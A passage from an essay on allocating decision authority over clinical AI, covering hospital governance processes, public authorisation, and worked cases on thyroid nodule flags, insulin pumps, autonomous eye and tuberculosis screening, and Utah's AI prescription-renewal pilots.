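Liu and Liu use the term "unclaimed decision" for a consequential choice about a system's purpose, threshold, population or priorities that no one clearly takes responsibility for justifying to the public. The sepsis threshold determines how many cases the software will miss, yet it could easily become an unclaimed decision that nobody has actually made. The developer supplies a default and expects hospitals to adjust it, the hospital's IT department leaves it alone because it looks like a medical matter, and the doctors assume that somebody has tested it.

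The remedy is to name who is responsible for each decision before anything goes wrong. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that every system have a named clinical owner and an oversight body drawn from several professions. Before the system is used, that body would approve its purpose, the patients it may be used for, its prohibited uses, the measures staff will use to monitor it, and how incidents will be reported. The vendor may supply documents and updates, but the hospital remains responsible for authorising the system and keeps its own record of which version is running.

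A named owner also needs authority and a budget, or she becomes another moral crumple zone, higher in the institution. If the owner of the sepsis software can't suspend it or pay for an investigation, naming her gives an injured patient someone to blame but changes nothing on the ward. Berz mentions no-fault compensation schemes, in limited areas, for harms that no one can trace to a particular party. These would pay the patient without years of litigation, but someone would still have to find and fix the fault.

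### A hospital process with the power to stop

There are many plans for governing AI in hospitals, but far fewer published results. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review with searches up to March 2026, screened 10,175 records and found 19 frameworks, about half of them by researchers based in North America.

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, runs a process called ABCDS Oversight (for "algorithm-based clinical decision support"). *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes its four phases. In the first, developers build a model and test it on past data. In the second, silent evaluation, the model runs on current patients but its output doesn't influence their care. The third tests its effectiveness in use, and the fourth is general deployment. The checkpoints between phases act as stop points, according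 to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, so a model that fails one doesn't go on to the next phase. Duke had 52 models in the process when it published its account.

The silent phase gives the hospital knowledge that no bedside reviewer could have. By running the Epic Sepsis Model silently for a few months, a hospital could have compared its alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis. Before any doctor had to respond to an alert, the hospital would have seen how few alerts were right and how many sepsis cases had produced none.

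Duke's process is probably weaker after deployment. *AEGIS*, which proposes a rival approach, notes that Duke relies on committee review and periodic human monitoring, and doesn't specify how to detect drift, the gradual change in patients or data that makes a model less accurate. AEGIS would check continuously and use fixed thresholds to sort each new version of a model into approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. This is faster than waiting for a meeting, but somebody still has to choose the thresholds, and it might be that no one takes responsibility for that choice, as happened with the sepsis threshold.

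Another large health system has published the decisions from its governance process. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports ten deployments, two retirements and one non-deployment across nine applications. The applications included software that predicts sepsis, detects COVID on chest X-rays, screens emergency patients for fall risk and forecasts crowding so managers can adjust staffing. Applications that predated the process went through an abbreviated review.

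The single non-deployment is the most informative of these numbers, since it suggests that the process can do more than approve. The two retirements are less informative because the paper uses "retirement" for removing software that staff no longer need, not for removing it because of errors or poor performance. So the figures don't show whether the process would detect a failing system. Because they only count decisions, they also don't show whether the process made patients safer.

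### Cost, speed and the patient nobody on the committee has met

A hospital that controls its own software has to judge systems that it may have bought to save money and wants running soon. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, an evaluation of NHS services in England, shows how awkward this can be. Each NHS Trust, the organisation that runs a group of hospitals, had its own approval procedure and forms, and many wouldn't or couldn't process paperwork in another format. Some governance groups met so rarely that projects stalled until the next meeting. Suppliers' staff, including AI experts and relationship managers, often attended the planning meetings.

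Suppliers know the product best, so it makes sense to include them in the discussion, but they also want the sale. A hospital with no AI expert may rely on the seller to explain the risks. One response is to change who sits on the committee. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, calls for AI and informatics experts, clinicians and patients to review systems. It also suggests that hospitals turn to specialty societies for help with training and credentials, much as they already combine their own checks on surgeons with specialty board certification.

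Members the hospital appoints can still feel pressure to approve. Liu and Liu therefore want at least one person or body outside the team that deployed the system to be able to trigger a formal review, on grounds fixed in advance. This could be a patients' council, an ethics committee or the safety office. For example, the hospital could agree that the patients' council may demand a review if doctors reject more than a third of the sepsis alerts for two months running, whether or not managers think the problem is serious enough.

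The objection that no committee sees the patient is harder to answer. The old man who wanted only comfort told a nurse on his ward one evening. A committee could have required the software to read nurses' notes or given the night doctor ten minutes per case, but it could not have known what he would say. Even with a perfect rule about notes, someone still has to understand that "no more fuss, please" from a dying man may be a refusal of treatment, and go and ask him.

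Defenders of institutional control should accept this, and most do. Green would keep human oversight that works, and Berz leaves the decision with the clinician. The danger comes from managers who treat the institution's general knowledge as a reason to overrule the people who know the case. According to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, staff had to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is very strong institutional control. A hospital can reasonably require doctors to look at a recommendation and record why they departed from it. But if it punishes them for departing too often, it in effect becomes the final arbiter for patients its managers have never met.

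### Whose approval counts

Even if a hospital committee is competent, independent and careful, patients could still ask who gave it the right to decide. Liu and Liu distinguish institutional approval from public authorisation. Institutional approval consists of the legal, professional and organisational permissions that let a hospital use a system. Public authorisation requires that the hospital be able to justify its use of power to the people subject to it, and that those people can influence the terms and reopen the question later.

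Software that sorts referrals to a specialist by urgency may predict very accurately which patients will get worse soonest. But "urgent" could also mean in the most pain, unable to work, or most likely to benefit. Each definition moves different people up the queue, and measuring the software's accuracy can't show which definition to use. If the hospital's committee picks one, it is deciding what is fair on behalf of everyone waiting.

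Individual consent doesn't solve this. A patient may decline to let AI take notes during her appointment but still be in a queue that AI manages. Even if she agreed to the queue, her consent wouldn't cover the people who wait longer because of her place in it. Liu and Liu distinguish between voice (influence over the system's purpose and rules), contestability (a way to get a particular decision reconsidered) and exit (a practical way to avoid the system). Ploug and Holm's rights to contest and to refuse give a patient at least partial contestability and exit, but no voice.

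An official body can approve something the public hasn't accepted, as two English cases show. Analyses of care.data, a programme for sharing patient data, found failings in public engagement, transparency and safeguards, despite its claimed public benefit. The partnership between London's Royal Free hospital trust and the AI company DeepMind raised concerns about data use and accountability. Liu and Liu caution that neither case shows their own framework would have worked.

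They set three minimum conditions for a consequential system. People must be able to find out that it exists, those it affects must have a say before the hospital fixes the system's purpose and rules, and somebody outside the deploying team must be able to trigger a review. Hospitals would also answer five questions about the system: what it is for, who benefits and who bears the burdens, whom it excludes, what choice and recourse people have, and whether its authorisation is still justified. A good answer to one can't make up for a bad answer to another, so an accurate triage system would fail if nobody could challenge it. Scrutiny should be greatest where the clinical consequences are serious, the system affects many people, its effects are hard to reverse and patients can't avoid it.

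Liu and Liu admit that their framework is untested, and that it could delay useful systems, tire out the people whom hospitals consult and favour large organisations that can afford the process. They suggest that a small clinic use its existing patient advisory group, a few interviews and shared templates. Even that would be too much for software that schedules cleaning, but a few months of argument seem reasonable for software that decides who sees a cancer specialist first.

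Hospitals have always ranked referrals without asking anyone, and their rankings were often open to the same complaint. But a consultant who sorted letters by hand could make an exception for a letter that troubled her, and the next consultant might sort them differently. Software applies one definition of urgency to every letter, possibly in every hospital that buys it, so a mistaken definition does more damage and there is more reason to argue about it before the software is used.

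Public authorisation wouldn't give each patient control either. Liu and Liu distinguish the collective power to pause a system from an individual veto over a shared service. A patient who argues unsuccessfully that the queue should prioritise pain can still refuse her own operation, but she can't change how the queue is ordered.

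## Three cases that test the answers

Most medical uses of AI involve a series of decisions made by different people, as with the referral queue and the operation. Three cases show who decides what: a thyroid scan, an insulin pump, and software that screens eyes or renews prescriptions without a doctor's review.

### A nodule in the thyroid

An endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound. She sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Toro-Tobon and colleagues use this case to argue that clinicians can't be the failsafe for AI. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she rejects it and the tool is right, cancer treatment starts late and she may be liable for the delay.

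| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How suspicious a nodule must look before the tool flags it | The developer, or the hospital if it can change the setting |
| Which images the tool receives | Whoever holds the ultrasound probe |
| Whether this nodule gets a flag | The tool |
| Whether to recommend a biopsy | The endocrinologist |
| Whether to have the biopsy | The patient, if somebody offers it |

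A hypothetical example shows how much the first decision matters. Of 1,000 nodules, 50 are malignant, and the tool has two possible settings. The sensitive setting flags 90% of the malignant nodules and leaves 80% of the harmless ones unflagged. The strict setting flags 80% of the malignant nodules and leaves 90% of the harmless ones unflagged.

| Setting | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are cancer |
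|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 45 | 5 | 190 | 19% |
| Strict | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |

The sensitive setting finds five more cancers and causes 95 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra cancer. The strict setting is more accurate overall, with 895 nodules classified correctly against 805, but it misses twice as many cancers. Many small thyroid cancers grow so slowly that they never cause harm, so a sensible person could prefer either setting. Whoever chose the setting made this trade-off before any doctor or patient had a say.

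Suppose the hospital uses the sensitive setting and gives the endocrinologist the final say. She thinks 155 of the 235 flagged nodules are harmless, and she is wrong about 5 of them. If she rejects all 155 flags, 40 cancers and 40 false alarms remain. The strict setting would have found the same number of cancers with 95 false alarms, so her judgement is worth having. But she also misses 5 cancers while sparing 150 people a needless biopsy, which is 30 biopsies avoided for each cancer missed. A patient who would accept 40 needless biopsies to avoid missing one cancer should therefore want her own nodule biopsied, even though her doctor is probably right about the cyst.

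That calculation separates the doctor's contribution from the patient's. The doctor can estimate that a flagged nodule she considers harmless has about a 3% chance of being cancer. The patient should decide how much to worry about that chance, so the doctor has to tell her about the flag.

The estimate also depends on the doctor. According to *The human variable* (2026), the accuracy of thyroid ultrasound varies greatly with the operator's experience and scanning technique. If a less skilled doctor dismissed 15 cancers along with the 150 harmless nodules, she would avoid only ten unnecessary biopsies for each cancer she missed. Her technique may also affect the tool, which analyzes only the images she gives it, so a badly angled image could lead both of them to the wrong result.

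If the hospital had the final say and sent every flagged patient for a biopsy, it would override the doctor's knowledge of this cyst and the patient's view of the risk. It could instead have the tool mark as borderline the 100 nodules that only one of the two settings flags, 5 of which are cancers. The doctor could then tell each of these patients that she has a one in 20 chance of cancer and ask what she wants. The hospital would no longer have to choose one attitude to risk for everybody, but it would have to find time for 100 conversations.

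The patient has the final say only over care that someone offers her. She can refuse a biopsy, but if the doctor dismisses the flag without telling her, she has nothing to accept or refuse. She also can't order a biopsy that her doctor thinks is pointless. She can ask another doctor, but she will do so only if she knows there was a flag.

### An insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In the automated pump described earlier, a program uses a glucose sensor's readings to adjust the insulin dose. If it does so every five minutes, someone who took 30 seconds to approve each change would spend almost two and a half hours a day on approvals.

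| Decision | Who makes it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest glucose target the device allows and the most insulin it can give | The manufacturer, subject to the regulator | Once per version |
| The patient's own target and how much insulin she needs for a given meal | The clinic, with the patient | Every few months |
| What to tell the device about food and exercise, and whether to override it | The patient or a carer | Several times a day |
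| Small changes to the dose | The program | Every few minutes |

Within the manufacturer's limits, the patient is the final arbiter. She can give herself an extra dose, pause the pump or take over by hand. This makes sense because she knows things the sensor can't measure, for example that she is about to cycle home.

Her control has a physical limit, because nobody can take insulin back once the pump has delivered it. Suppose she needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers her glucose by 2 millimoles per litre. Her level before dinner is 8. She tells the device that the meal contains 90 grams when it contains 60, so the pump delivers nine units instead of six. The three extra units would eventually lower her glucose to 2, which is dangerously low. The program can stop giving background insulin, but that works slowly. Eating about 30 grams of sugar would work faster.

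Very low glucose also makes people confused or unconscious, so the error can disable the person who is supposed to correct it. When glucose is falling fast, an insulin pump should therefore cut the dose without waiting for the patient's approval and sound an alarm that somebody else can hear.

Giving the clinician the final say over each dose would make the patient less safe, because the clinic doesn't know what she is having for dinner. The clinic is better placed to judge the settings, because it can review several weeks of readings and notice that her glucose drops every Thursday night after swimming, a pattern she may have missed.

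The parties do clash over limits. Doctors advise women with diabetes to keep their glucose lower than usual during pregnancy. Suppose a pregnant patient and her clinic agree on a target below the lowest one her device offers. The manufacturer's limit prevails, even though the manufacturer has never met her. The limit protects users who would otherwise set a target that is dangerous for them. Some people with diabetes have built their own systems with open-source software, which gives them more control over such settings but leaves them to find the faults themselves.

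"The patient" may also be two people. The parents of a four-year-old run the pump and make every choice. At 15, the same child may want to skip a correction before an exam because she is afraid of going low, while her father, who can see the readings on his phone, wants her to take it. Neither the clinic nor the manufacturer can settle that from a distance, but the clinic can agree with the family beforehand which decisions she now makes alone and at what reading her father may step in.

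### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the screening system that Price discusses, for use in ordinary clinics. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers her to an eye specialist or advises her to be retested in a year, without a doctor having to look at the photographs.

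The clinic decides whether to use the system, and the patient decides whether to go to the specialist. Who has the final say about the diagnosis depends on the result. A specialist examines the patients whom the software refers and can correct a false alarm. If the software clears a patient, its answer stands until her next test, unless she develops symptoms or asks for an examination anyway. Otherwise, no human reviews a missed case, which is the error most likely to make a patient lose her sight.

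American payment rules are starting to treat such software as a separate service. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a July 2026 proposal for Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. The proposal would put 21 kinds of software-based service, including AI that reads retinal images, on a new payment track from 2027. The firm warns that paying per use could increase use without a clear benefit to patients, because each extra reading costs the seller almost nothing.

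### Clinics with no specialist

An invented rural district shows how many diagnoses can be missed if a specialist must confirm every result. Of its 1,000 diabetic patients, 100 have eye disease that needs treatment. A visiting specialist has time to read 200 sets of photographs a year. The software flags 85 of the 100 patients who need treatment and 90 of the other 900.

If the specialist has to confirm every result, the district can screen only 200 people and will find about 20 cases. If the software may clear patients by itself, the specialist can read the photographs of all 175 flagged patients and find up to 85 cases. The software misses 15 people, fewer than the 80 who go undiagnosed when the specialist must confirm every result.

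She also has time to check 25 of the 825 patients whom the software cleared. This is a weak safeguard because a random 25 would include, on average, less than one of the 15 missed cases. Several districts would have to pool their checks to notice the software getting worse, and a health ministry is better placed to organise this than a visiting doctor.

Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, are more worried about what patients lose. They discuss software that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania and is designed for places without a trained reader. In an early study there, the program gave a higher score to a person with tuberculosis than to one without it about 84% of the time. They write that patients don't learn that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human check. Someone whose disease the software misses goes home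 untreated and may infect others. A study in Zambia found that AI could match radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but Brown and Yamoah found no formal way for patients there to question a result either.

Brown and Yamoah draw on published studies and guides to using the software, and acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied how patients in the region experience such systems. Some clinics may therefore tell patients more than the paper suggests. Brown and Yamoah want three minimum standards: patients should know that an autonomous system is involved, get an explanation suited to them, and be able to count on a human override.

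The last of these would defeat the purpose if a radiologist had to approve each X-ray, but a nurse could instead have the authority to send a sputum sample for testing when a man has been coughing for a month, whatever result the software gave for his X-ray. The patient could ask for the same test. This requires a nurse, a laboratory and a written rule, which a clinic without a radiologist may well have. It wouldn't catch people who have no symptoms, but it would give a human the final say when someone at the clinic knows something that the X-ray doesn't show.

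### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has been testing how far a wealthier place should go in letting AI handle prescriptions. In January 2026, the state made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the state promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company meets the safety and privacy terms of a contract. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) adds that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

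The patient answers questions online, and the AI checks which drugs pharmacies have given her. It is allowed to renew about 190 drugs for up to 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which drugs the AI may renew | Doctronic and the state, with advice from doctors and pharmacists |
| Which drug the patient takes in the first place | Her original prescriber |
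| Whether to recommend renewal or pass the case to a doctor | The AI |
| Whether the renewal goes to the pharmacy | In phase one, a doctor who works with Doctronic; later, the AI |
| Whether to ask for a doctor's review | The patient or the pharmacist |
| Whether to take the drug | The patient |
| Whether the pilot enters its next phase, or ends | Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy; Doctronic may also end it |

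Human review shrinks as the pilot advances. According to Healthesystems, a doctor approves each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, doctors check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone, and a monthly review follows. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of only 10% of cases in phase two.

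Reviewing a decision afterwards gives less control than approving it beforehand. A doctor who reads a 90-day renewal a week after the AI issues it can still stop the remaining 83 days of a bad prescription, but cannot prevent a reaction to the first tablet. Where doctors review only a sample of renewals, the AI is the final arbiter of the rest unless the patient or the pharmacist objects.

Fierce Healthcare also reports the results of the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The first doctor agreed with 65 or 66 of these and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the rest, leaving about two that neither doctor approved. The AI passed the other 28 requests to a doctor, and the doctors thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them.

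These figures are encouraging, but the published agreement rate of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. By that measure, adding reviewers can only improve the AI's score. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case from information the AI had gathered. The state has started an independent review.

One of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more drugs, since doctors had found it overcautious. This is the same sort of choice as how to set the thyroid tool. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, so it shouldn't decide alone how many unsafe renewals are acceptable to reduce needless delays.

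Seven months after the start, the pilot was still in phase one, so its results show how often doctors agree with the AI, but not what happens when it acts without them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes a status report from about the third month, in which officials wrote that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found ways people might abuse the system, though the Office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office didn't yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

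In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They had learned of the pilot only after it started, and they argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians also argued that a refill request can be when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse.

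Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said the pilot was safe because a doctor reviewed every decision in phase one. That answered the board's worry about the present, but the plan is to remove the doctor's review if the results are good enough.

The board's position assumes that doctors examine each refill carefully. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that a covering doctor often approves refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. The office concedes the comparison is imperfect, since a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know her.

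The memorandum is mainly about what the AI doesn't see. Doctronic's system relies on a record of dispensed drugs, which doesn't reliably include laboratory results or hospital notes. Suppose a hospital doctor tells a man to stop taking a blood pressure drug. The prescription may still look active, and if he is confused about his tablets, he may ask the AI to renew it. Access to his full health record could prevent this. The Office still recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, but not require them, to share their records or have a free video appointment, because a requirement would shut some of them out. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The dispute about clinics without specialists therefore arises in rich countries too.

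The Office also proposed tighter rules. Doctronic would drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from its list, and patients on certain drugs that prevent blood clots would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The company would delete a clause in its terms of service claiming that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". A cap on damages, set at the greater of $200 or six months of fees, would no longer apply to renewals. Without those last two changes, patients could have borne most of the cost of mistakes in decisions made by the AI.

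Patients in the pilot have some of the protections that Brown and Yamoah want. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and where they can complain. Patients must acknowledge this before they continue, and they can also ask for a doctor. Giving them the final say over the renewal would amount to selling the drug without a prescription. That might be reasonable for some drugs, but patients can't feel some side effects, such as a falling potassium level.

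Utah has kept the pilot and approved others. In *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Stevens (2026) reported on the launch of three more in October. One of them, Nolla Health's, goes further than Doctronic's because its AI issues first-time prescriptions, for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, then review those for the next 400 patients weekly afterwards, and then check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

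According to Holland & Knight, Nolla's AI must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a patient who shouldn't get the drug before it can move to the next phase. The strength of the second test depends on how many such patients turn up. If there are 20 among the first 100 and the AI catches them all, its true miss rate could still be 14%, because an AI with that rate would catch all 20 about one time in 20. Each prescription also carries a clinician's name, but in the last phase most will be issued without that clinician seeing them. This fits the description of a moral crumple zone unless the company takes the blame for its software's mistakes.

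### Dividing the final say

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight means stopping or changing a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. Systemic oversight means watching many outputs and redesigning or retraining the system. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. In Utah, Doctronic's doctors provide real-time oversight, and the Office provides compliance oversight by enforcing the contract.

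These layers fit the three cases well, but they divide up the work of preventing harm, and the cases also involve choosing aims, such as whether a 3% chance of cancer justifies a biopsy. An overseer can't settle that question by finding faults in the system. The cases suggest assigning the final say according to what each decision depends on. A decision that depends on facts about one case should go to the person who has those facts, such as the doctor looking at the cyst or the woman who knows what she ate. One that depends on how a patient values the possible outcomes should go to that patient. One that depends on how a system performs across many people should go to an institution that can count the system's errors and change or stop the system.

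This division makes each party's job manageable. The endocrinologist doesn't have to discover that the tool does badly on certain scanners, and the hospital doesn't have to guess how much a patient fears cancer. The division also allows software to act alone on decisions that are frequent, small and easy to correct, as long as a person controls the limits.

### When the decisions collide

The division works only if people agree on what kind of decision they face, and in Utah they didn't. The Office describes renewals as routine work that guidelines can settle, which makes them suitable for software under institutional control. The Medical Licensing Board describes each one as a clinical judgement. Each description fits some renewals, and nobody can always tell which before looking at the patient. The AI is supposed to pass complicated cases to a doctor, so the software does much of the sorting.

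An earlier decision can also remove the choice that someone would have made later. Under the strict thyroid setting, a patient with a borderline nodule may never learn that she could have had a biopsy. The manufacturer's limit rules out the pregnant woman's target before she and her clinic discuss it. Institutions can reduce these conflicts by setting a range and letting patients choose within it, but any range excludes some patients' choices.

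Splitting the final say can also give each party a veto. Suppose a treatment needs four approvals, and each party independently blocks 5% of good prescriptions by mistake and catches half of the bad ones. Together they stop about 94% of the bad prescriptions but let only about 81% of the good ones through. That may be a good tradeoff for risky surgery, but it is a poor one for a blood pressure drug that most patients need to keep taking. Utah avoids part of the problem by having the AI pass doubtful cases to a doctor, who can still approve them.

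Some conflicts remain no matter how carefully the parties divide the work. Suppose the software in Tanzania flags a man's X-ray, the nurse agrees that he probably has tuberculosis, and he refuses the sputum test. His claim to decide about his own body is as strong as the thyroid patient's. But he shares a room with three children, who have no say in his decision and may catch the disease from him.
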